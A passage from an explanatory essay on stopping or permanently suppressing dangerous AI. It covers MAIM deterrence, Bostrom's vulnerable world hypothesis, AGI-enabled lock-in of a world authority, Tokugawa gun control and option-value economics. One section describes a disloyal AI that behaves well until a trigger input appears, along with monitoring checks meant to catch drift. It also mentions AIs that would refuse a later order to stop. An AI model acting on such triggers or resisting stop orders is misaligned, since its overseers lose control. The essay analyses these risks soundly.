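Leaving the future open also raises a moral problem. A commenter who largely agreed with Soares noted that an open future could include torture. For someone who thinks preventing extreme suffering matters most, leaving it open is a substantive moral choice, and possibly a terrible one.

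Soares's two steps are therefore only partly separable. A group that banned a narrow class of systems, published its reasons and gave other parties the power to end the ban would impose less of its own preferences on the future than one that did none of these things. But the more easily others could end the ban, the less it would protect against the danger that justified it.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

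Several actors trying to stop rival AI projects could instead hold one another back. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) describes a situation in which any state that aggressively tries to dominate AI alone can expect its rivals to sabotage the attempt. The paper calls this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War situation in which neither side could launch a nuclear attack without being destroyed in return. A developer planning a pivotal act would be a target for this kind of sabotage.

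They think this is already the default, because states have the means to sabotage AI projects and a strong motive to do so. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) also considers it a possible default if sabotage is easy enough. States might escalate from covert interference to destroying data centres, or the threat alone might restrain them.

Mutual deterrence should discourage racing, whereas Critch fears that a pivotal act would encourage it. If rivals will disable the leader's project, a state gains little by getting ahead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) notes that a racing state tries to slow down its adversary, while mutual deterrence slows down both states.

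Under MAIM, each state that can sabotage the others' AI projects has a veto, so development beyond the danger point can resume only if all of them consent. This spreads power more widely than a pivotal act would, but countries too weak to carry out the threat would have no say. Hendrycks and colleagues discuss joint off-switches and other ways to keep the standoff stable, and do not mean it to last for decades. MAIM is therefore an attempt at delay, and the outcome depends on what the states agree on before it breaks down.

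Deterrence through mutual sabotage could break down in several ways. Each side has to see what the others are doing, but AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* argues that what a rival can observe, such as chips and data centres, probably does not predict progress accurately. A state might miss a breakthrough in algorithms or attack a harmless project. There is also no clear equivalent of a missile launch. Wildeford and Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work* warns that confrontations over AI could be more dangerous than the Cuban missile crisis, partly because the rules of engagement are much less clear.

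Sabotage could also become harder. If developers learn to protect their projects against everything short of missiles, only the threat of missiles remains, which *Against racing to AGI* calls "a dangerously unstable situation". A government might wrongly doubt that a rival would start a war over a training run.

The AI Frontiers article *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* replies to Wildeford and Delaney that a state with the only superintelligence could completely dominate the others, so its rivals could not rely on its promises. Russia, for example, would not be reassured by a US promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes. This argument convincingly explains why states might attempt sabotage, whether or not anyone recommends it. But it does little to show that they would attack the right projects at the right time, or that the victim would not retaliate.

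By September 2026 there was little sign of the restraint that MAIM is supposed to produce. President Trump said that "Whoever wins AI wins" and saw no reason to slow down. *Trump Stupidity and Recklessness vs Superintelligence* (2026), a hostile opinion article in Common Dreams, contrasts the warning from Hendrycks and colleagues with an executive order that compares America's AI effort to the Manhattan Project. If the threat of sabotage were already deterring states, a government should see its own open bid to win as reckless. Perhaps governments do not yet believe superintelligence is close enough to fight over, in which case MAIM remains untested.

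Kluth, in *The AI panic needs some nuclear metaphors*, doubts that Cold War deterrence is the right comparison. Rivals who face the same choice repeatedly can learn to cooperate, but he thinks AI is changing too quickly for that. He prefers the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and each hopes the other will swerve. *We're all going to die?*, an essay by a political scientist, argues that deterrence works on states, much less well on terrorist groups, and perhaps not at all on an AI. MAIM might stop a government from building a superintelligence, but once one had escaped control, there might be nobody left to threaten.

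## A world authority that suppresses technologies permanently

A developer that disabled every rival AI project might have to become a world government to stop the projects from starting again. Some philosophers have separately considered world government as a way to keep the most dangerous technologies out of everyone's hands. A ban on these technologies would probably last only as long as the authority that enforced it. No government has come close to lasting forever, but some researchers think advanced AI could change that.

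### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial technologies, and grey ones are mixed or moderately harmful. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nobody has drawn one yet, which Bostrom attributes to luck rather than wise policy. If the urn contains a black ball and people keep inventing, they will eventually draw it, and they cannot put it back.

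Bostrom's main example starts in 1933, when the physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction. Real atomic bombs need plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are hard to make. Bostrom asks what would have happened if a bomb had needed only a sheet of glass, a piece of metal and a battery. The American government might have closed every physics department, but the expelled students would have wondered why, and some would have worked it out. Scientists abroad would have made the same discovery. In what Bostrom calls the optimistic scenario, governments might have responded to the destruction of the first few cities by confiscating glass and batteries, raiding homes and executing people on the spot for owning forbidden materials.

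The hypothesis is that if technological development continues, people will at some point acquire capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation Bostrom means anything at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's people, or a fall of more than half in world output that lasts over ten years. The default condition has three features:

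- States cannot reliably stop individuals and small groups from doing things that almost everyone condemns.
- No reliable mechanism makes states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few people would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Bostrom describes four kinds of vulnerability, which call for different remedies.

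| Type | Bostrom's example | Who causes the disaster | What might prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | "Easy nukes" | A few malicious people, once mass destruction is easy | Very effective policing in every country |
| 2a | "Safe first strike" | States that gain by attacking first | Global governance |
| 2b | "Worse global warming" | A great many people, each doing slight damage for their own benefit | Rules that every state enforces |
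| 0 | "Surprising strangelets", a physics experiment that destroys the planet | Well-meaning people who misjudge a hidden risk | Caution by everyone able to run the experiment |

Type 1 requires the most policing. Bostrom thinks it plausible that more than one person in a million would use such a weapon and that no punishment would deter them. In a world of eight billion, that is more than 8,000 people. He guesses that halving their number would cut the risk by only 5 or 10%. Nobody knows in advance whether a new weapon would let one person kill a million people or everybody, so the number of attackers needed to devastate civilisation could be anything from one to thousands.

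### Policing the world

Bostrom favours giving up some especially dangerous lines of research, such as using lasers to enrich uranium, and developing protective technologies faster than destructive ones. He does not propose stopping technology in general. That would require ending nearly all inventive activity everywhere, which he considers unrealistic, and success would bring "permanent stagnation", itself a catastrophe.

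A temporary ban on a weapon could buy time, but that is enough only if a defence eventually arrives. If destruction remains easier than protection however far technology advances, the world stays vulnerable for as long as anybody can use the weapon. A temporary ban would then only postpone the disaster, so the case for a permanent ban is strongest here.

The remaining general remedies are policing and global governance. For policing, Bostrom imagines a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a neck tag with cameras and microphones. Software screens the recordings and passes anything suspicious to an officer, who can speak to the wearer or send a drone or the police. He calculates that this would take less than 1% of world output if it cost $140 per person per year. Global governance would also be necessary, because if even one country refused to watch its citizens, somebody could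 make the weapon there.

Bostrom thinks that with both in place, the authority could suppress dangerous acts while most scientific and technological development safely continued. But an authority with those powers could also suppress any technology it disliked, and little would stop it.

He leaves open whether the hypothesis is true, though he thinks it would be unreasonable to be confident that it is false. He also says that he has hardly discussed the arguments against surveillance and world government, and that readers should not take this to mean they are weak. He concludes only that the hypothesis gives one reason for these powers, which people must weigh against the others. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, Hanson (2018) doubts that technology is making the world more vulnerable in this way and warns against relying too much on governance.

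Bostrom argues that governments would have to build the surveillance system before they knew they needed it. Building it would take years, but a scientist could publish a discovery one week and a blogger could explain how to misuse it the next. Governments could leave the system mostly switched off, but Bostrom admits that this would create "turnkey totalitarianism", a system that a later ruler could turn on. He suggests requiring several independent parties to approve each use. That would help against one bad official, but much less against a government that controlled all those parties.

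### What a singleton would gain and lose

An authority able to police the whole world and overrule any state would be close to a singleton. In his earlier essay on the idea, Bostrom argues that any singleton could solve global coordination problems that may be insoluble without one. It could end arms races, prevent a wasteful scramble for resources in space, and stop one state or group from using a decisive technological lead to harm everyone else. He thinks a singleton will probably form eventually.

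The main danger of a world authority is that it might govern badly. When a single country is badly run, other countries may overtake or invade it, its people may emigrate, and reformers can point to neighbours who live better. Technologies that its government failed to develop can arrive from abroad. None of these corrections would work against a world authority. If it banned a useful medicine by mistake, there would be no other country where doctors could show that the medicine worked.

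Bostrom suggests that a good singleton might deliberately preserve different societies within it. This would produce some evidence about what works, but the evidence would improve the central authority only if its leaders were willing to learn. In the 2019 paper, Bostrom warns that a world government captured by a pernicious ideology might never allow the experiments that could show people a better way.

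### What has ended past regimes

Permanent suppression requires an authority that almost never falls, and history offers many ways to fall. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, examine several of them. Holden Karnofsky, a founder of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, gives an overlapping list in a post on what he considers a weak point in his own writing about AI (Karnofsky, in *Weak point in "most important century"*). Together they cover most of the main causes:

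- Rulers die, and their successors want different things. The economist Bryan Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. But an analysis by Sandberg suggests that without ageing the average dictator would stay in power only four years longer, presumably because most lose power in other ways first.
- Subjects revolt. They may win because the army joins them or stands aside, or because they are strong enough to defeat it.
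- Rulers make mistakes, and even a strong government has never been able to see or control everything its people do.
- Outsiders intervene. Hitler's "Thousand-Year Reich" lasted 12 years, and the Aztec empire about a century. Outsiders can also undermine a regime by example. According to Caplan, Soviet party members lost faith in their system partly because people elsewhere were obviously richer and happier.
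- New technology changes who has power and what people believe. Farming probably made people more willing to accept hierarchy, and the printing press helped to spread Protestantism.
- Droughts, changes in climate and shortages of resources weaken governments or the societies they depend on.

### Guns in Tokugawa Japan

The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers of Japan from 1603 to 1868, are the best-known example of a government that supposedly suppressed a weapon until outsiders arrived. Portuguese traders brought matchlock guns to the island of Tanegashima in 1543. Its lord bought two and ordered a swordsmith to copy them, according to *Guns in Early Modern Japan*, a text from Japan's transport and tourism ministry. Guns then played an important part in decades of civil war.

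Noel Perrin, an American professor of English, made the rest of the story famous in his 1979 book *Giving Up the Gun*. According to a Kirkus Reviews summary that year, the gun had beaten the sword by 1575, and Japanese weapons were arguably better than European ones. After 1637 the Japanese turned away from guns for more than 200 years, until Commodore Perry's American fleet arrived. Perrin took this as proof that people can abandon a technology, and that an economy without growth can support a prosperous and civilised life. The historian Watt (1979), in his review *A Giant Step Back*, could not see how it proved the second claim at all.

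Historians of Japan reject the central claim. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, reports that they have found large numbers of guns in the villages:

- In some major parts of the Kumamoto domain, villagers owned 1,630 firearms in 1634 and 2,173 in 1641, so the number rose by a third across the very years when Perrin says the Japanese gave them up.
- In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain had more than 1,000 guns, while its warriors had only 200.
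- The 955 households on Shiiba mountain had 436 guns for hunting in 1745, and 586 by 1836.

Some of these increases may only mean that officials were counting more carefully, but even the lowest figures are too high for a country almost free of guns. Samurai Archives, an online encyclopedia, reports estimates of 150,000 to 200,000 firearms in circulation at any one time.

The "sword hunt" of 1588, which came before Tokugawa rule, also did less than its text suggests. Its first article ordered villagers to give up all weapons, including guns, but the second mentioned only swords and short swords. Enomoto explains that the order was mainly meant to distinguish warriors from villagers by controlling who carried swords. Officials elsewhere explicitly allowed villagers to own guns for killing the boar and deer that damaged crops.

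The Tokugawa government restricted the making and owning of guns, while gunsmiths kept supplying the government itself. But the long peace probably mattered at least as much. According to Samurai Archives, Howell (2009), one of the historians who have refuted Perrin, argues in *The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan* that country people came to see guns less as weapons and more as farm equipment. People with no war to fight had little demand for military guns, so the absence of these guns from battle is weak evidence of how well the government could have suppressed them.

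Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman use the older version of the story, from Jared Diamond, in which Japan suppressed guns almost completely. Their point about outsiders still holds after the correction, because the shoguns had no power over gunmakers in Europe and America. When an American fleet came in 1853, the government had a strong reason to rearm, and it fell 15 years later. Disorder at home also contributed to the return of guns, since people around the capital had begun to treat them as weapons again in the 1840s.

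### The arithmetic of survival

The Tokugawa shogunate lasted 265 years, a long time for a government but far short of permanent. If a regime has a 1% chance of ending each year, the probability that it survives *n* years is 0.99ⁿ. About 7% of such regimes would last as long as the Tokugawa did, and hardly any would last a thousand years.

| Chance of ending each year | Survives 100 years | Survives 1,000 years | Survives a million years |
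|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.004% | Practically never |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Practically never |
| 0.00007% | 99.99% | 99.9% | 50% |

For a world authority to have a 50% chance of lasting a million years, its risk of ending in any given year would have to be about one in 1.4 million, which is more than ten thousand times lower than 1%.

To last for geological periods, an authority has to deal with everything that could end it, including causes that nobody has thought of. Suppose six independent causes each have a 0.2% chance of ending the authority in any year. It then has an even chance of lasting about 58 years. Eliminating five of the causes raises that only to about 346 years.

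### How AGI could remove each cause

Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue that AGI would make it possible for a world authority to suppress technologies permanently. They assume AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any human, and an institution that already has uncontested military and economic dominance. They claim only that somebody could build such an institution, not that anyone will. One of the goals they say it might pursue is enforcing a ban on certain weapons of mass destruction.

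The first problem is remembering what the founders wanted. Laws are short, and their writers die. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a technology they had never heard of. An institution with AGI could store an artificial mind that had spent a long time discussing difficult cases with the founders. It might also store emulations of the founders' brains, if that became possible. Suppose the founders banned engineered viruses, and three thousand years later somebody designed a virus to deliver a medicine. The institution could start up the stored mind, explain the case and ask whether the ban covered it.

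Stored minds might become corrupted, but computers can correct errors by comparing copies. If each of three copies has an independent 1% chance of an error at a given position, the majority will be wrong there about 0.03% of the time. With five copies, this falls to about 0.001%. More efficient error-correcting codes achieve the same reliability with much less storage. The calculation assumes that errors are independent, but a meteorite that hits the computer would destroy every copy in it. The institution would therefore keep copies in many places, so that only a worldwide disaster or a deliberate attack could destroy them all.

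Natural disasters on that scale are rare. The philosopher Toby Ord estimates that the chance of one destroying humanity this century, or causing a collapse from which it never recovers, is about 1 in 10,000. If that risk stayed constant, human civilisation would have a 37% chance of surviving it for a million years. An AI civilisation should do better. Large asteroids and volcanoes threaten people mainly because dust blocks the sun and crops die, but machines don't need crops and could run on nuclear power.

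A harder problem is that an AI has to learn about a changing world, and what it learns might change its goals even if its memory works perfectly. The institution could use several checks:

1. It could regularly reset its working systems to a state that it had already tested thoroughly.
2. For important decisions, it could start several fresh copies of the original mind, tell each about the situation in a different order, and let them discuss it. If their answers depended on the order, something would be wrong.
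3. Copies that had learned less could supervise those that had learned more, and object if their aims seemed to have changed.
4. It could study the internal workings of its systems for signs of disloyalty.

Testing could miss a disloyal AI that behaves perfectly until it sees something its testers could not produce, such as the factors of an enormous number. One proposed safeguard is to supervise systems closely whenever they meet an unfamiliar input. If some argument reliably led the AIs to doubt their purpose, the institution could prevent them from ever encountering it. In the extreme case, it could stop all progress in philosophy, or in technology as well.

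Loyal AIs would also protect the institution against revolt. Past rulers needed soldiers and police, who might change sides. If AIs replaced them and ran the power stations and factories, the population could not bring down the institution by refusing to cooperate. The institution could also assign a separate AI to watch each person.

The paper considers this surveillance affordable if computing keeps getting cheaper. It estimates that renting enough computing power to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022. Using that much to watch each of eight billion people around the clock would have cost about $700 trillion a year, roughly seven times the output of the world economy. The paper reports that computing has historically become 6 to 300 times cheaper per decade. At those rates, the cost would fall to 1% of the 2022 world economy in 12 to 37 years. Less surveillance might be enough,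 because the paper suggests the institution would mainly have to stop people from building weapons of mass destruction, creating a rival power or escaping into space.

An institution that ruled the whole world would have no outside rivals, at least until it encountered an alien civilization. New technology would also threaten it less, because an invention would be unlikely to let a powerless group defeat an institution with overwhelming resources.

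The paper expresses most confidence about preserving information and preventing disruption, and somewhat less about AIs keeping the right goals, because not every source of drift can be ruled out. It expresses especially high confidence that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because the civilisation could stop changing altogether. Leaving aliens aside, it concludes that stability for a trillion years is more likely than not to be possible.

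All this depends on solving alignment. The paper argues that lock-in needs only a relatively easy version of it, because human-level AI would be enough and a dominant institution could use slow and expensive methods without worrying about competitors. That is reasonable once the institution is dominant, but it may face plenty of competition before then.

### Lock-in escape velocity

An authority would not need all of this at the start. Forethought's essay on path dependence describes what MacAskill calls "lock-in escape velocity". Suppose the leaders of a world government can probably hold power for 10 years. They use that time to make another 20 years in power likely, then use those 20 years to prepare for the next 40, and so on. They could make particular laws permanent later, once they had decided what they wanted.

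MacAskill does not attach risks of failure to these terms, but simple assumptions show how much depends on them. If the government has a 10% chance of falling in each term, its chance of completing ten terms is

0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35.

Those ten terms add up to 10,230 years. The government is likely to last far longer than a regime with a constant yearly risk because each term is twice as long as the last, so the same 10% risk is spread over twice as many years. It would have about a 17% chance of completing 17 terms and so lasting more than a million years. But if the risk stays at 10% per term, the government will eventually fall.

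Now suppose its leaders learn from experience, so that the risk starts at 10% and halves each term. The chance that the government never falls is

0.9 × 0.95 × 0.975 × 0.9875 × … ≈ 0.81.

Most of the danger then comes at the beginning. A government that lasted 70 years, long enough to complete its first three terms, would have about a 98% chance of lasting forever.

The argument depends on the risk continuing to shrink quickly. It might instead level off because of some danger that the leaders never learn to control. If it fell from 10% to 1% and stayed there, the government would still end eventually, though its terms could double so many times first that this took millions of years. It is also far from certain that a government can double the length of its terms at all. No past government has managed it for long, and MacAskill's argument relies on AGI to make the later terms possible.

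This makes the early years of a ban unusually important. A forestaller that stopped everyone else from building AGI for only ten years could build its own in that time. Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone* gives MacAskill's estimate that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, has a better than one in three chance of starting within ten years. If he is right, a monopoly that looks temporary could cover the period when permanent control first becomes possible.

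### Giving up AGI or keeping it

A world authority has good reasons to suppress new technology. New technology is one of the main things that could bring the authority down, and its AIs would face fewer confusing cases in a world that never changed. AGI would be an obvious technology to ban, because it could help rebels invent all the other forbidden ones. But if the authority gave up its own AGI too, it would lose the stored minds and loyal enforcers that might have made it permanent.

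| What could end the authority | Everyone gives up AGI, including the authority | Only the authority keeps AGI |
|---|---|---|
| Death and succession | New leaders may drop the ban | Stored minds outlast the founders |
| Changing aims | Each generation interprets the ban afresh | Copies of the original mind interpret it |
| Revolt | Soldiers and police can change sides | Loyal AIs do the enforcing |
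| Outside rivals | None while the authority rules the world | None while the authority rules the world |
| New technology | Someone may secretly build AGI first | The authority starts far ahead of any rebel |
| AGI itself | Little danger while the ban holds | It may turn on its owners, or someone may seize it |

Under universal relinquishment, the authority is still a human government, though an unusually powerful one. Even with a 0.1% chance of falling each year, it would probably fall within a thousand years. The next government could reconsider the ban, so the likely result is a delay, perhaps a very long one. The delay might end badly if the knowledge survived and several groups raced to use it as the authority collapsed.

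A world authority that bans AGI for everyone else but keeps it for itself is more likely to make the ban permanent, and much more likely to lock in everything else. It would use AGI to interpret the ban, watch for violations and resist any attempt to remove the ban. Other people would have to trust the authority, but they would have good reason not to, because it had exempted itself. States that expected to be excluded from the monopoly might fight to prevent it.

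Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman point out that an institution might rely on a limited kind of AI because its goals are more stable, and forbid anything more capable. Their argument requires only human-level AI, so an authority could ban superintelligence completely and still keep the tools that would make its rule permanent. They also think it plausible that AI well below human level in some areas, or the right combination of other technologies, would be enough. Giving up AGI would therefore make permanent rule harder, but perhaps still possible.

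MacAskill describes another possibility, in which countries share the enforcement. Two countries could agree on a treaty and build all their military and police AIs to obey it, if each could inspect the other's systems well enough to be sure. No single government would have a monopoly, but the treaty might be just as hard to escape. If both countries later regretted a ban, their own AIs might still enforce it unless the treaty included a way to change it.

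### Would it really last?

The economist Robin Hanson doubts that immortality would bring either world domination or stable values. In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* (Hanson 2022), he points out that firms, clubs, cities and nations can outlive their members, yet their values often change greatly. Software does not die, but it "consistently rots", meaning it gradually stops working well. Immortals could also compete with one another, so one would have to defeat all the others before it could impose its values. This seems remotely possible to Hanson only if a single AI improves itself so quickly that nobody can catch up, which he considers unlikely.

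Hanson's examples show that a long life is not enough to prevent drift, but they are weaker evidence about an institution designed to resist change. Cities and firms replace their people and rarely try to restore their founders' opinions. Software often fails because other programs and machines change around it, which would happen much less if an authority had frozen technology. The checks that Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman propose are meant to prevent this kind of drift. But nobody has tested them on any institution, let alone for a million years, so Hanson's examples are still a reason to be less confident that the checks would work.

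Hanson also expects any power that ruled Earth to meet competition from aliens in roughly a billion years. This challenges the word "forever" more than the fear of lock-in, because a ban that lasted a billion years would be permanent for any purpose people on Earth could care about.

Karnofsky agrees with Hanson that competition is the hardest cause of change to remove. Technology might end ageing and make disorder much easier to control, but it would not obviously stop societies from attacking one another. He gives three ways that competition might end. The first country to build AI that automates research could end up the equivalent of centuries of progress ahead of the others. The great powers might divide up the galaxy and agree not to interfere with one another. Settlements in space might also be much easier to defend than to attack.

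The future may become predictable even if competition continues. Karnofsky describes a galaxy in which military rivalry favours the most aggressive and hardest-working beings until they occupy most of it. Nobody would have chosen this outcome, just as nobody chose the dominance of light water reactors. Bostrom argues for a world authority partly because it might prevent such an outcome.

Karnofsky also points out that a society has to keep choosing to stay open, but may need to choose lock-in only once. If there were a 0.1% chance each year that some government locked in the future, the chance of lock-in within a thousand years would be 63%. This calculation assumes that people never learn to prevent lock-in, and Karnofsky says he is far from confident in his thinking on the subject.

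MacAskill wants to stop any one set of values from taking over, and is willing to have institutions that limit competition between countries. Hanson's most important objection is that an authority strong enough to do this could itself fix the world's values, probably much faster than competition would. He is right that such an authority creates the danger it is meant to prevent, so anyone who proposes one has to explain what would limit it once it had no rivals. But this danger doesn't show that having no authority is safer, particularly if the vulnerable world hypothesis is true.

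### A ruler who gives up power

MacAskill accepts that even a global dictatorship would not necessarily fix the future. Forethought's essay notes that the dictator might later cede power or reconsider how to use it. If either were reasonably likely, the world would not yet be locked in.

Even a dictator who never dies might eventually give up power. If he has a constant 0.1% chance of doing so each year, the chance that he does is 63% within a thousand years and more than 99% within five thousand. For his rule to be permanent, he must be as unlikely to change his mind as he is to be overthrown.

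MacAskill expects that people will eventually be able to alter their own beliefs and preferences precisely, so a dictator could make himself unable to doubt his cause. He could also hand enforcement to AIs that would refuse a later order to stop. Even if he did neither, he would never have to listen to an opposing argument or justify himself to anyone. MacAskill adds that people who seize power over the whole world are more likely than average to be sadistic or psychopathic. The constant 0.1% is therefore probably too optimistic.

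Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman suggest that perhaps almost nobody would want to build an institution whose goals even its builders could never change. They also describe one that could be changed only in a few approved ways, such as by democratic vote or moral reflection. A world authority of that kind could enforce a ban for as long as people supported it, and use the same loyal AIs to protect their right to vote against the ban. This safeguard would depend on who could vote. MacAskill expects most future beings to be AIs whose preferences somebody has chosen, and an authority that had designed most of the voters would have little reason to expect them to end the ban.

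## The Hells Canyon dam and the value of waiting

An authority that permanently suppressed a technology would have to judge its value before anyone had much experience of it. In the early 1970s, economists developed a theory of such decisions, in which a step is irreversible but people may know more later. Much of the work grew out of a dispute over a proposed dam in Hells Canyon, on the Oregon-Idaho border.

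Hells Canyon is the deepest gorge in North America. The Snake River carries a lot of water between its steep, narrow walls, which makes it an excellent place to generate electricity. A public body from Washington State and a joint venture of four private power companies each applied to the Federal Power Commission for a licence to build at a site called High Mountain Sheep. Stewart Udall, the Secretary of the Interior, wanted Congress to consider a federal dam instead. The Commission's examiner found no evidence that a federal dam would be better, according to the text of the case on FindLaw, and in 1964 the Commission gave the licence to the private companies.

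In *Udall v. Federal Power Commission* (1967), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned this decision because the Commission had not properly examined the case for federal development. Until then the dispute had mostly been about who should build the dam, but Justice William Douglas's opinion also told the Commission to consider whether it would be better to build later, or not at all. There were already eight hydroelectric dams between the site and the ocean. The ruling stopped the project only temporarily (Bailey 2017), and the Commission then held new hearings.

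### How much the canyon had to be worth

John Krutilla, an economist at the research institute Resources for the Future, testified at those hearings. He and two colleagues published the analysis in *The Economics of Environmental Preservation* (Fisher, Krutilla and Cicchetti, 1972).

Economists usually measured a dam's annual benefit as the money it saved compared with the next cheapest source of electricity. They worked this out for the year of construction and assumed that it would never change. By that method, High Mountain Sheep was worth $2.9 million a year. The canyon in its natural state looked much less valuable. The three economists estimated that a dam would cost visitors $895,000 in its first year:

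- $420,000 for fishing and other recreation along the river, at $5 a day;
- $185,000 for hunting in the canyon;
- $290,000 because hunting would become less enjoyable for those who continued.

These figures favor the dam by more than three to one. But Krutilla and Cicchetti (1972), in *Evaluating Benefits of Environmental Resources with Special Application to the Hells Canyon*, explain why comparing single years is misleading. The cost of electricity from fuel-burning power stations had fallen by about 4.5% a year for two decades. A dam keeps the technology it was built with, so it saves less money as other power stations improve. Meanwhile, a growing and richer population wants more wilderness, and nobody can replace the canyon.

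Allowing for cheaper alternatives reduced the gross value of the dam's electricity by only 5 to 10%, but it cut the project's net value by about half because the dam had only a small cost advantage. For example, if a dam produces electricity worth 100 at a cost of 90, a 5% fall in that value halves the profit.

With a discount rate of 9%, the dam's future net benefits came to $13.8 million in present value. The economists assumed that visits to the canyon would at first grow by 10% a year, until it was full after 20 years, and that the value of each visit would grow by 5% a year. On those assumptions, every dollar of benefit in the first year represented about $172 over the canyon's whole future. The canyon therefore had to be worth only

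$13,809,000 ÷ 172.35 ≈ $80,122

in the first year to be a better choice than the dam. The estimate of $895,000 was 11 times as much.

The estimate was rough, because the researchers had multiplied visitor days by assumed prices without studying demand for each activity. But it could have been much too high without changing the conclusion. When they varied their main assumptions, the benefit needed in the first year ranged from about $40,000 to $147,000, and their estimate was six times even the highest of these figures.

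The conclusion depends much more on growth in the canyon's value. If that value had stayed at $895,000 a year forever, the canyon would have been worth only about $9.9 million, and building the dam would have been the better choice. Steady growth of around 2.5% a year would have been enough to favor preserving the canyon, and the economists assumed far faster growth than that, at least for the early decades.

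Fisher and colleagues also assumed that electricity would keep getting cheaper. Oil prices rose sharply in 1973, the year after they published, which shows how quickly such an assumption can fail. They had already pointed out that leaving the canyon alone, unlike flooding it, could be reversed if energy costs stopped falling.

In December 1975 Congress created the Hells Canyon National Recreation Area and prohibited new dams on this part of the river. Unlike building the dam, that decision is reversible, because a later Congress could repeal the law and the site would still be there.

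### Why irreversibility alone is not enough

Irreversibility can be a reason not to build even if everyone knows exactly what will happen. Imagine a dam that is worth 5 a year more than the canyon for ten years and 5 a year less for the following thirty. A government that could remove the dam for free should build it and take it down after ten years. If it can't remove the dam, it would gain 50 in total and then lose 150 (ignoring discounting), so it should not build. Fisher and colleagues proved a general version of this result.

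In their model, however, putting off the decision gains nothing. The dam's advantage over preserving the canyon only shrinks with time, so they concluded that the government should build it immediately or never. Waiting becomes valuable in itself only if people are uncertain about the future and expect to learn more about it. Krutilla and Cicchetti listed the canyon's option value among the losses they had not measured.

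Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, added uncertainty and learning. Henry (1974), in *Investment decisions under uncertainty*, reached a similar result using the example of a ring road around Paris that might destroy public forests.

### The value of learning

Their result is easiest to see with only two periods. If a government builds a dam now, it gains 10 immediately and 50 later. If it waits, it loses the immediate 10 but can still build and get the later 50. A preserved canyon is worth nothing now and either 100 (with probability 0.4) or 10 (with probability 0.6) later. The government will know which by the second period.

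| Decision | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Build now | 10 + 50 = 60 |
| Preserve the canyon forever, whatever happens | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 10 = 46 |
| Wait, but learn nothing before choosing | The better of 50 and 46, which is 50 |
| Wait, learn the canyon's value, then choose | 0.4 × 100 + 0.6 × 50 = 70 |

An official who replaced the uncertain value of the canyon with its average, 46, would build immediately. Henry proved that this kind of shortcut leads to too many irreversible decisions. An official who expected to learn the true value would wait, then build unless the canyon turned out to be worth 100. Waiting doesn't require a dislike of risk, because both officials are trying to get the highest average result.

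Quasi-option value is the expected value of what people will learn, given that they don't take the irreversible step now. Here it is the difference between waiting with learning and waiting without it:

70 − 50 = 20.

The net gain from waiting is smaller, because the government could have built at once:

70 − 60 = 10.

The two figures differ by 10 because the government has to give up the first period's electricity, worth 10, to get information worth 20. If it waits and learns nothing, it ends up with 50 instead of 60.

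The distinction matters because quasi-option value can be positive even when waiting is a mistake. If the dam gave 25 immediately instead of 10, building now would be worth 75. Waiting and learning would still be worth 70, so the government should build now, even though quasi-option value would remain 20.

Economists have confused the subject by using similar names for both figures. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, reserves "quasi-option value" for the first figure, 20. Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck call the second "option value" in their 1994 book on investment. The OECD's *Quasi-option value*, a chapter in a guide to cost-benefit analysis, uses the term for the net gain, giving a value of 10 here.

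Traeger also shows how to reach the right decision from the quasi-option value. Building now is worth 14 more than preserving the canyon forever. The government should compare that 14 with the 20 from learning plus another 4 from being able to build later even if it learned nothing, since 50 is 4 more than 46. These add up to 24, so waiting is worth 10 more than building now.

### Real options

Dixit and Pindyck's real options approach applies the theory of financial options to ordinary investments. The owner of an option to buy a share can wait to see what happens to its price, but loses that freedom by buying. Similarly, a company that builds a specialised factory gives up the chance to find out first whether people want its products, and can't get its money back if they don't. It should therefore count the lost chance as part of the cost of building, and may be right to wait even if it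 expects the factory to be profitable.

For this reason, waiting does not always favour nature or caution. The irreversible step may be either destroying a forest or spending a great deal of money to protect one.

Waiting is also useful only if people learn something that could change their decision. If the government has a probability *r* of learning the canyon's value in time, waiting is worth 50 + 20*r*, which is more than 60 only if *r* is above one half. And if the canyon could never be worth more than 45, the government would build whatever it learned about the canyon. The forum post *Adding important nuances to "preserve option value" arguments* adds that the action itself might improve with time, which is another reason to wait. But it warns that delay often reduces the benefits gradually, and sometimes means missing the opportunity altogether.

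There is little evidence of how large these values are in practice. The OECD describes a study of forests in Costa Rica, which found that uncertainty justified preserving more forest but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how much the forests benefit the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, the value people put on being able to wait a year and learn more was over 75% of what they would pay for cleaner water. The survey was small and its questions were hypothetical. Hells Canyon is closer to the Costa Rican result, because the economists could make the case for preserving it without estimating the value of what people might learn.

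### When waiting can also do lasting harm

So far, the worst result of waiting is that the government loses some electricity. Now suppose that waiting also carries a probability *q* of a lasting loss *L*. The value of waiting falls to 70 − *qL*, so it is better than building now only if

*qL* < 10.

The government can accept up to a 10% probability of losing 100, but only a 0.1% probability of losing 10,000. Either choice can now have an irreversible result.

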